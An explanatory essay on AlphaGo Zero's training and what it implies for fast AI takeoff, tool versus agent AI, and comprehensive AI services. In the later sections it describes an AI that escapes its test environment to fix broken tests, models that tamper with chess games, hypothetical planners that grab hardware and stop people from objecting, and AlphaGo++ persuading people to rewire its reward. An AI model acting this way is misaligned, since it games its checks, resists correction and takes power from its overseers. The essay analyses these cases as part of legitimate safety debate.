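In October 2017, the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* accurately reported that AlphaGo Zero had needed only three days of training to beat its predecessor. But the same training run looks different when measured in games, computing power or years of research, and each measure matters to a different part of the argument about fast takeoff. The number of days shows how little time people might have to react once training begins. Computing power determines who could afford the training, and the years of earlier work show how much warning there was.

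### Days and games

How many days a run takes depends largely on how many chips work on it. Self-play games are independent, so twice as many machines can play twice as many in a day. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street, *accelerating self play learning in go*, compares AlphaZero with two later projects that trained Go programs in much the same way. DeepMind trained AlphaZero for several days on thousands of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Facebook's ELF OpenGo took more than a week on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Leela Zero, which used computing power donated by volunteers, took more than a year to reach the top level. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) describe QZero, a program that learns from scratch by a different method, without search. They trained it for five months on modest hardware.

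AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, or about 19 a second. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 1,300 years to play that many, and nearly 8,000 years to match the 29 million games of the 40-day run. A player who kept up that pace from age six to 20 would have played about 51,000 games, roughly 1% of the program's three-day total, so the program learned far more slowly per game than a gifted child does.

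Yudkowsky, however, was comparing the program with humanity and its centuries of Go, not with one player, and that comparison supports his point. If a million people each play ten games a year against one another, they play five million games, about as many as AlphaGo Zero needed. AlphaGo Zero also needed fewer games than the first AlphaGo, whose value network learned from 30 million self-play games. But each of AlphaGo Zero's games took much more computation, because the program searched before every move.

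Outside Go, the number of attempts often matters more than the number of days. Suppose each attempt at a task takes an hour and nobody can simulate the task. One system would need about 560 years to make 4.9 million attempts, and a thousand systems in parallel would need almost seven months. The three-day figure therefore applies only to tasks that a computer can simulate very quickly, or to systems that learn from far fewer attempts than AlphaGo Zero did.

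### Computing power

Yudkowsky's 2017 post begins by mentioning that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs and became superhuman after three days of self-play. The finished program played its matches on four TPUs, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that it was also trained on four.

Training AlphaZero took far more computing power than playing with it. It played on four TPUs, but DeepMind used 5,000 to generate its training games. In the four hours AlphaZero took to pass Stockfish at chess, those 5,000 chips did 20,000 chip-hours of work, which would have taken the four chips used for playing about seven months.

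Most of this computation went into search. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run required about 1.2 trillion simulations, at about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move. That is roughly 4.5 million network evaluations a second.

In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel put AlphaGo Zero's training at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. He did not specify whether this covers the three-day run or the 40-day run, which used a larger network, so the figure is best taken as a rough guide. He said that on a chart of the computing power behind the leading AI systems of the past decade, most follow a smooth exponential line, but AlphaGo Zero is far above it. DeepMind had spent much more on this program than anyone was then spending on other AI systems, so part of the gain in Go strength reflects higher spending.

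In the Future of Life Institute's March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that the first AlphaGo's ratings also varied with hardware. DeepMind had tested many versions of the program, some on one machine and some spread across several. He also noted that other Go programs had already begun improving through deep learning. He thought this made AlphaGo's jump slightly smaller but did not remove it.

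A graph of Go programs' strength by date also mixes the effects of better methods and bigger machines. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, plots the results of public games between leading programs and people, and warns that the programs ran on very unequal hardware. At one event in November 2014 they ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui less than a year later.

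### Years of research

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) measured how long computer Go took to get from beginner level to the top for AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and programs played better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence, but AlphaGo Zero later beat that version 89–11, so it would be at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version could win even 11% of its games against him.

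By this count, the field took more than 30 years to cover the range that AlphaGo Zero covered in about three days. The early dates are uncertain because programs rarely played in human tournaments, so Grace had to rely partly on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. AlphaGo Zero built its knowledge of Go from nothing during the three-day run, but it used a search method and a network design that researchers had spent years developing, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

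Go programs were improving faster just before AlphaGo than their reputation suggests. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board to even the game. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* records that the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a top-ranked professional, with handicaps of five and four stones in March 2012. A year later Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, another top-ranked professional, with four. DeepMind started the AlphaGo project in 2014, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with no handicap. The handicap fell by four stones in three years, and the true gain was larger because Ishida, who was in his sixties by 2013, was weaker than Lee.

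Some forecasts made before the matches gave an earlier date than the common estimate of at least ten more years. In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take a program to become superhuman at Go, and Bowling said five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength as it stood in 2011 and predicted that computers would overtake people in four years, which was only one year too early. The trend then slowed, so the same extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Still, Yamashita's simple extrapolation did better than much expert opinion.

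### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' standard method for deciding whether an invention broke a trend is to calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate the new result represents, then subtract the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those above 100 years large.

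AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so discontinuities should be less common in technology in general. The completed case studies include chess but not Go. Another of the group's pages, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, mentions the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with one system, but says the group had not investigated it. AI Impacts would give such a case more weight if people had already been trying to improve the measure that jumped.

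The method can still be applied to figures that Paul Christiano used in 2021. He estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that the best version in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, so the discontinuity was 11 years, just over the threshold for a moderate one.

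But the result depends on where the measurement starts. On DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Lee was about 1,750 points above the 2012 program and about 1,450 below the best version of AlphaGo Zero. The gain from the 2012 program to AlphaGo Lee equalled almost nine years of progress and took four years, while the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero equalled about seven and took little more than a year and a half. AI Impacts measures from one record to the next. By that method, Go had two discontinuities of about five years each, both below the threshold. Christiano also allowed at least two years for the faster hardware that the programs used during play, and he noted that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top.

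AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The only notable smaller jump, in 2008, equaled four years. In its 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero scored 57%, counting each draw as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps such leads small, but AlphaZero still gained far less over the best existing program in chess, where people had worked hard for decades, than AlphaGo Zero gained in Go with a similar method.

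### The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

This difference between the two games was central to Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to transform the world, but through progress that people could see building up. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who held that view. In September 2021 they discussed the point in a long online chat with Ajeya Cotra, who researches forecasts of advanced AI. MIRI published the chat as part of a series.

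Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes an argument of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. AlphaGo added a small amount of new thinking to mostly existing technology, yet it "broke trends on Go performance". Smooth progress in the underlying technology therefore did not produce smooth progress in its capabilities. If general AI works the same way, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may be far less capable than one with all 20.

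Christiano replied that Go programs had improved so quickly because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" beforehand. The programs had almost no economic value, so few people worked on them. A well-funded team can leap ahead in a neglected field because nobody has yet made the easy gains. He distinguished between innovations, which start small and can arrive suddenly, and industries, where many people spend large sums and progress becomes more predictable. Hanson had objected that Go was too narrow to be evidence about general AI, whereas Christiano's objection would apply to any neglected field.

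Christiano's estimate of how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend grew during the conversation. He began by measuring strength in stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, so at first he saw little to explain. The later version looked perhaps five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky objected that stones might understate the gain, because the strongest players differ by only a few stones, and that someone looking back can always find a measure that makes events seem predictable. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his trend came from a graph made before AlphaGo. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, his best guess rose to about ten years ahead, which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5".

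Yudkowsky was right that the jump was large, and Christiano gave a plausible reason for it that does not apply to every field. The chess results favour Christiano's reason, although Yudkowsky attributed them to DeepMind caring more about playing several games with simple code than about maximum strength at chess.

They also disagreed about which measure of progress matters. Yudkowsky argued that having nearly all the technology needed to build a self-replicating organism might have less than a tenth of the effect of having the organism itself. AI, he argued, could likewise have little economic impact until it crossed some threshold and no longer needed the human economy. Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies that had changed the world so abruptly. Yudkowsky answered that a suitable graph could make even nuclear weapons look gradual. AI Impacts' results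 partly support him. The group found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead of the trend in explosive energy per dollar.

### What a gradual view rules out

Christiano conceded that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI that improves AI developed as AlphaZero did, but he did not expect it to. People can measure AI's ability to advance AI research without human help, and he expected that ability to rise continuously, with useful but limited systems appearing well before decisive ones. He would have been very surprised if, in less than a year, AI systems doing this research went from being much slower than human researchers to causing an intelligence explosion.

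In November 2021, after the release of EfficientZero, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle what would count against this view. The program learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and its average score was nearly three times that of the previous best program given the same amount of play. By one outside estimate, an earlier DeepMind system would have needed four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky thought such a large jump, in research he considered close to general AI, contradicted Christiano's view unless Christiano could explain it away.

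Christiano said that he had never claimed such jumps were impossible. He made two claims about what usually happens:

- When many people are already making steady progress in a field, large jumps are unlikely, and most of the total progress does not come from them.
- When a field is worth a lot of money, many people will work in it.

He was therefore only mildly surprised by a fourfold gain on a little-studied benchmark. Earlier gains on it had been about fourfold and twofold, by his guess, and few people had tried to improve on them. He would have been much more surprised if that Atari paper had supplied a crucial ingredient for robotics, where large, well-funded teams were already at work. A single success of that kind from an uncrowded field, when AI was a few orders of magnitude short of transformative, would have seriously challenged his view.

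Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still expect a sudden takeoff, because he thought the decisive advance might come from a line of research that few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano predicted that any AI close to transforming the world would come from a field with much more investment than language models had in 2021. That was the clearest testable difference between them, and by late 2026 events favour Christiano. The most general systems come from the most heavily funded part of the field, and the doubling of progress that METR measured at Anthropic is the kind of intermediate stage he expected. His view implies that people should see the acceleration building up, but it also allows progress to become so fast that they may not have many years to respond.

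Christiano's predictions depend on how crowded a field is, which is a weakness because people can disagree about that after the event. Christiano suggested measuring it, for example by how many people work on a problem and how much they spend. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano too rarely said which concrete events would or would not fit his view. Christiano similarly complained that Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo as a success without offering new predictions they could bet on.

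### What a strong Go program cost later

The computation needed for training fell quickly after DeepMind showed that the method worked. David Wu of Jane Street developed KataGo, an open-source program that also learns from self-play. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a 19-day run on at most 28 GPUs. The run matched the strength of ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation. The table gives approximate chip-hours for four Go runs, calculated from the durations and chip counts above. For AlphaZero, it counts only the chips that generated games.

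| Go training run | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 170,000 |
| AlphaZero, *Science* paper | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 1,560,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | More than a week | More than 336,000 |
| KataGo | Up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | At most 12,800 |

Comparing TPU hours with GPU hours is rough because the chips differ in how much computing they do in an hour. But KataGo used so much less computing power that this doesn't matter much, and the reduction came mainly from better training techniques. People later found ways to beat KataGo with deliberately strange play, so its rating overstates how reliable it is.

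In 2021 Andy Jones showed in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that the computing power needed also follows regular patterns. He looked for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a system's performance from its computing power. As Patel and Eric Jang explain in the interview, Jones found that a program can make up for less training by searching longer during play, or for less searching by training more. He could also use results on small boards to predict how much computation a larger board would require.

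This supports Christiano's remark that AlphaGo's later gains came from much more computation "with pretty predictable scaling". If strength rises predictably with computing power, a sudden increase in computing power can cause a sudden jump in strength, and somebody who knew how strength scaled and how much computing power would be used could have predicted the jump. Nobody outside DeepMind knew both in 2016, so the progress could be regular and still surprise the public.

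Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, rebuilt a strong Go program in 2026 during a sabbatical. He used donated computing time worth about $10,000, spending about $4,000 on early experiments and $3,000 on the final training run. He estimates that the original work took a whole DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Anthropic's Claude ran the experiments, while Jang gave feedback and interpreted the results with it. His code and results are public, and he reports in *AutoGo* that his best model wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo.

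Jang did not repeat AlphaGo Zero's achievement for $3,000, though. His program trained against KataGo, which was already superhuman, whereas AlphaGo Zero played only itself. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether his system could learn from random play. Training against a single opponent can also teach a program to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, so a 77% score against KataGo does not prove that Jang's program is stronger than KataGo against other opponents.

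However, several of Jang's methods for reducing computation would help a program that learns from scratch. He found that a network needs little computing power to learn how to judge the end of a game on a 9-by-9 board, and that this knowledge transfers to the full board. He thinks starting on small boards could considerably shorten the early stage in which AlphaGo Zero was still catching up with a network trained on human games. Faster chips also let him use a simpler training setup than KataGo's.

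Jang says the cost fell because being first always takes much more computation than catching up. The first team does not know which parts of its method matter, and it puts getting a result ahead of saving money. Later teams can copy the method, drop what was unnecessary and train against the first team's program. In Go, this let a person with a small budget reach a level that had recently required the resources of one of the world's richest companies. This example counts against the idea that the first laboratory to build a powerful system would keep its lead for long, provided that others can study its method or play against the system.

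## Go programs as evidence that superhuman AI can remain a tool

AlphaGo Zero improved quickly, but it never did anything except play Go. Some writers took this as evidence that an AI can far surpass people at a hard task and still be a tool, with no purposes outside that task. If the same holds for more capable systems, people could get much of the benefit of superhuman AI without having to control a superhuman agent. How strongly the Go programs support this hope depends on what "tool" means.

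### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky set out the idea of tool AI when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend it, partly because the institute seemed to assume that any very capable AI would be an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for the software to trick anybody, because it has no overall quantity to maximise. He described the difference between tools and agents as two steps:

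1. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then shows people the calculation, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. An agent carries out the best action.

If programmers can separate scoring the options from acting on one, they can build a tool that displays the scores instead of an agent that acts on them. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson had answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of general AI. He was less sure that intelligence always involves scoring the options before acting on one.

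Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool might need more data, and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could identify what data would help and people could collect it. Others thought that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He saw no reason why people could not run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Somebody might still build an agent to gain power before rival teams did. He thought the remedy for that was security measures, because a person that reckless was unlikely to wait for a theory of how to make agents safe.

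### Three meanings of "tool"

Discussions of tool AI often run together three claims about a system:

- **It takes no actions in the world.** People read its output and decide what to do.
- **It has no goals about the world.** It does not choose its outputs for the effects they will have there.
- **It does not plan.** It does not search through sequences of actions for one that leads to a good result.

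Karnofsky defined a tool as a system that does not act, and argued that it would have no goals either. His tool can still plan, since its first step is to work out the best action. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* therefore renames the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions.

| Claim | Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it | AlphaZero |
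|---|---|---|
| Takes no actions in the world | True. The driver decides whether to follow the route. | True, in that its moves change only a simulated board. |
| Has no goals about the world | True | True. Its value estimates concern only the result of the game. |
| Does not plan | False. It compares whole routes. | False. It searches through possible moves and replies. |

A driver decides whether to follow a route from Google Maps, but AlphaZero played millions of training games without anyone reviewing its moves first. That makes it an agent in Karnofsky's scheme, though a harmless one, because its moves could affect nothing outside a board game. Its record is therefore weak evidence about whether human review would make a planner of real-world actions safe.

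The Go programs suggest that such review would be difficult. Even professionals misjudged AlphaGo's first games against Lee Sedol. A person shown a superhuman program's preferred move and estimated chance of winning often cannot check either except by playing on. One reader of Karnofsky's post made the same point about plans. The reader argued that driving directions are probably harmless, but that people who carried out a big, complicated plan without understanding it could unknowingly help an AI take over the world.

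### The argument from unlimited computing power

Eigil Rischel gave a precise version of the argument from Go in an online forum. Rischel claimed that no amount of computing power would make AlphaGo Zero turn the world into computers in order to find the best possible moves. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to reproduce the results of a tree search that the network itself guides.
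2. The search contains only what the rules of Go define: positions, legal moves and winners.
3. More training therefore brings the program closer to perfect play. It does not favour moves that would improve the program's future play by some other route.
4. The program has no way to learn that people exist, that it runs on a computer, or that a move could affect either.
5. So extra computing power gives better Go and nothing else.

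Rischel meant this to hold even if some clever series of moves could manipulate people into helping the program. For example, a bizarre move might intrigue DeepMind's engineers so much that they gave the program ten times as many chips. The program's search includes only board positions, so it evaluates the move only by the positions that follow. If the bizarre move wins 40% of games and an ordinary move wins 60%, the program plays the ordinary one. Training would not change this, because it labels each position with the result of that game, not with what happened to later versions of the program.

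Another forum user asked whether AlphaZero, given only more training, would eventually decide to break out into the physical world to get more computing power. The user thought it could become vastly superhuman at Go without doing so. With enough computation, the user argued, it might stumble on a series of moves that crashed the program, but crashes would probably happen long before anything like an escape from its virtual machine.

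A crash of this kind requires no knowledge of the outside world, so the argument has a real gap. If a bug made the rules code declare a win after some odd series of moves, training would reinforce those moves, because it records only the result the code reports. But the program can learn to exploit a bug only if doing so wins games. Taking over other computers would require a long series of correct steps, most of which would bring no reward, and the program would have to find them all by accident.

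The argument is sound for AlphaGo Zero, but it does not reach far beyond that program, and Rischel said explicitly that it was no argument against dangerous AI in general. The user who asked about AlphaZero also asked how much less bounded a task could become before a system trained on it stopped attending only to the task. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, was unsure whether the method would extend to such tasks. "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily," he told Quanta Magazine (2018). If they don't, the confinement to a bounded task that made the program safe also limited its uses.

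### Programs that model the world outside the board

A much older remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, seems to contradict Rischel. Eric Drexler, who later proposed the AI services model, recalls talking around 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky said that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. Such a machine could always use more hardware, because chess has far too many sequences of moves to check.

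To adopt the subgoal of producing more computers, Minsky's machine needs a model of the world in which computers exist, more computers lead to better chess, and its own actions can produce them. AlphaZero's model contains only the game.

AlphaZero's search method would work just as well with an accurate model of the real world, because it picks whatever leads to the best results in the model it has. In a hypothetical case, somebody gives it such a model, the ability to act in the world, and a chess match to win tomorrow. On its present hardware, it has a 60% chance of winning. If it first tries to get more hardware, there is a 50% chance that it succeeds, which raises its chance of winning to 90%, and a 50% chance that people object and take some of its machines away, which lowers it to 50%. Trying therefore gives it a 70% chance overall, so the search would select that plan. If the model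 also contains a reliable way to stop people from objecting, the search would select that instead, because it gives a 90% chance of winning.

This imaginary system would seek resources and resist interference without being programmed to do either. Both behaviors follow from an ordinary goal once the search can consider actions that affect hardware and people, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. A commenter replying to Rischel made the same distinction, writing that it is safe to find the best move in a given tree but dangerous to find the best move given that the man in the next room hates computers and will try to switch you off.

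A system that only gives advice can have the same problem. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps does not manipulate its users because it leaves their reactions to its directions out of the calculation. A planner that included those reactions could get a better score by choosing directions for their effect on the driver, even if it only displayed the directions and so took no actions in Karnofsky's sense.

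In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers whether a Go program could learn about the outside world by itself. The question comes up in his discussion of wireheading, in which an animal or a machine stimulates its own reward system instead of doing what normally earns the reward. In experiments in the 1950s, rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. AlphaGo cannot do anything similar, because it can only place stones on 361 points and has no information about the code that determines whether it has won.

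But Russell attributes this to an artificial separation between the program and its environment, and to the fact that AlphaGo "is not very intelligent". He imagines a more intelligent version, AlphaGo++, designed more like a human-level AI. In self-play it wins about half its games however good it becomes, because its opponent is a near-exact copy of itself. The hypothesis that the world is just a Go board does not explain where the opponent's moves come from, or what "physics" supports AlphaGo++'s own decisions. AlphaGo++ works out the laws of the computer it runs on by experimenting, and concludes that other beings must exist. It tests whether these beings can interpret patterns of stones, develops a language, and eventually persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always receives +1.

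AlphaGo++ abandons Go and takes control of its score, while Minsky's machine gathers resources to play better. Russell is more concerned about systems that learn from human approval, because a person provides the reward and the system could learn to control that person. He proposes designing AI to treat a reward signal as information about what people want, so that tampering with the signal would only destroy information the system needs.

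More computing power would not turn AlphaGo Zero into AlphaGo++, which is a different program. Nothing in AlphaGo Zero's loss function rewards explaining where the opponent's moves come from, and its training procedure naturally produces a 50% win rate. Russell and Rischel can therefore both be right. But people who want an AI that makes discoveries will have reason to build in the curiosity that Russell describes, and AlphaGo Zero's good behaviour is not evidence of how a curious system would behave.

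### Whether a specialised system can acquire general goals

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a system like AlphaZero cannot become a general agent by improving itself. They dispute a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which agent-like behaviour emerges spontaneously from a powerful search process.

The argument starts from a standard philosophical theory of action, on which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Better beliefs do not supply desires, just as a better map does not supply a destination. In this argument, a machine counts as having beliefs and desires whenever attributing them helps to predict its behaviour, with no assumption that it feels anything. Intelligence is then separate from generality. AlphaZero is better than any person at reaching winning positions but can act in only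 one kind of situation, while a cat can act in many kinds of situation without being superintelligent in any of them.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it gives the rabbit a new desire to eat salad when it notices some. A desire to make as many paper clips as possible is also very productive, because combined with the belief that people will interfere, it can lead to a desire to remove them. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces into a winning position can produce a desire to push a pawn, but no desire unrelated to the board. It has no desire to win chess matches. They point out that a program with that desire and enough knowledge of the world would try to persuade people to play against it.

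The rest of the argument is that experience can confirm or correct a belief, but a new desire has to come from an existing desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. An unproductive desire cannot generate a more productive one. A specialised agent that improves itself therefore stays specialised, however intelligent it becomes.

Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent and mistake it for a specialised one. Their example is Iron Ore AI, which has the goal of producing pig iron but at first knows very little. As it learns more, it discovers ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg doubt that anybody would build such a machine by accident, but they leave a full argument for that view to other work.

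The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote a critical reply, and some of his objections are about terminology. He argues that if intelligence means success at one's own goals, however narrow, then a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. He would also rather say that vacuum-cleaning robots have no desires than that they have unproductive ones.

The more serious objection is that Jebari and Lundborg confuse two ways of acquiring a desire. A system can derive a new subgoal from a goal it already has, or training can change the system. Their rule about desires fits reasoning but not training. Before training, a program that will learn the video game *StarCraft* has no desires, and afterwards it acts as if it wants to win. The training algorithm produced this goal by adjusting the program's weights, and it might produce general agency the same way in a sufficiently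 complex environment. Whether that counts as spontaneous emergence depends on whether the "agent" includes the training algorithm or only the network being trained. Bostrom's example was an evolutionary search, which is a kind of training algorithm.

AlphaZero supports Ngo on this point, because its weights were random at the start and any desire to win at chess came from training. Jebari and Lundborg are right that it would never have become a general agent, but the better explanation is that its training contained nothing to learn except chess. The training environment is therefore the thing to examine in any new system. Another critic noted that a model like GPT-3, which learns to predict human text, could pick up agency from the many agents who wrote that text. The critic also found the Iron Ore category circular, because people might recognise such a machine only after it had done harm.

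Still, the distinction between productive and unproductive desires is useful. One commenter compared a robot whose code simply makes it twitch with one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it, and only the second has a reason to protect itself.

### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern cites the same Go programs to argue, on economic and technical grounds, that tools will lose out to agents.

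The economic reason is that people want results, and a tool gives them only advice. Human approval also limits speed. If people account for a share *h* of the time that a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human partners mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. Once programs had passed human level at chess, Karnofsky's arrangement, in which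 the program advises and a person decides, thus became a handicap.

Gwern's technical reason is that being able to act helps a system learn. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more than one that receives a fixed dataset. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

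AlphaGo began as what Gwern calls a tool AI, trained to predict human moves. Self-play then raised it from professional to superhuman strength by letting it explore positions that the human games never contained. Networks that learn only from human games can respond badly to a ladder that a strong player would never have started, because such positions are missing from the data. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, the network that learned only to imitate experts was also weaker than the self-taught one.

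The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gwern draws. AlphaGo acted in a simulator during self-play, so it shows that a system learns better if it can act, even if only in a simulation. People can train a program as an agent on a closed task, then use it as a tool that displays its preferred moves and their values. This is harder when nobody can simulate the task and the system has to experiment in the real world.

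Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. Google constantly tests variations of its products on users to increase usage, and drivers who follow the suggested routes change the traffic that the software then measures. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent", with a hidden goal that arose from its commercial use even though nobody designed it to be an agent. YouTube deliberately went further by replacing a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years and credited the new system's ability to lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending what they already knew.

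### A tool whose best plan is to become an agent

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that even a tool that never acts might recommend its own conversion into an agent. Suppose people ask it for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The more intelligent the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The conversion might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could produce an agent as a side effect, or arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect.

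Several readers objected that a tool does what someone asks and then stops. A person who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get directions to Timbuktu. But telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits only what the tool does, not what the plan contains. Another reader thought it more useful to ask whether systems were likely to behave this way if they were developed step by step from earlier tools that never had. The argument's main weakness is that a simple imaginary case may not carry over to real systems, and the discussion did not settle how far it does.

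AlphaZero could not recommend that people give it more chips, as in Armstrong's argument, because it can only choose legal moves in the game it is playing. The argument applies to a planner that can include itself in its plans as something people might use. If the planner describes its proposal honestly, people can refuse, as Karnofsky intended. The danger arises when people cannot follow the plan's consequences, or when the planner chooses its explanations for their effect on the reader.

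### What companies built

Karnofsky's claim that general AI would by default be a tool was also a prediction. About 11 years later, in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum user asked how well it had held up against the replies from Yudkowsky and Gwern. The most general systems then were language models that mostly answered questions. One respondent was surprised that they had so much general ability with so little agency, and thought Karnofsky's narrow claim, that capable AI need not be an agent, had described the situation quite well. Another thought development was clearly heading towards the agents that MIRI had worried about.

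Another writer answered Gwern by arguing that tools and agents would specialise. On this view, training on a fixed body of data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, so a large predictive model provides most of the intelligence, and developers add a smaller amount of reinforcement learning where they want it to act. The writer accepted that people would build agents and that humans need not stay in the loop.

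*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI labs are trying to make their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It adds that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven, whether or not engineers intend it. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

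By late 2026 the leading companies' models carry out long tasks as agents, as Gwern predicted on economic grounds. People remain involved to some extent, since Anthropic's staff told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants. But AlphaZero was harmless because it had no information about the world outside its games, whereas these models learn from human writing, which describes people, computers and off switches. Some general models given the task of winning at chess tampered with the game instead of playing it.

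## Go programs as an example of comprehensive AI services

Karnofsky argued that a very capable AI need not be an agent, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that general ability need not belong to any single AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of task, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A superhuman program that only plays Go seems to be one such system, and some readers of the report cited Go programs as examples.

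### From single services to general ability

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The system delivers a particular result with limited time and computing power. One of Drexler's main examples is machine translation, which turns text in one language into text in another. Some services would be agents, such as a self-driving car, which has to plan and act, but only to take its passengers where they want to go.

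Large services use smaller ones. A car that takes spoken instructions needs systems for vision, planning and speech, and perhaps another to coordinate them. Nobody can build a system in advance for every task people will think of, so the collection also needs services that develop new services. Drexler regards this as general intelligence in the full sense, because a collection that can produce any missing ability on request can do whatever a general AI could. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

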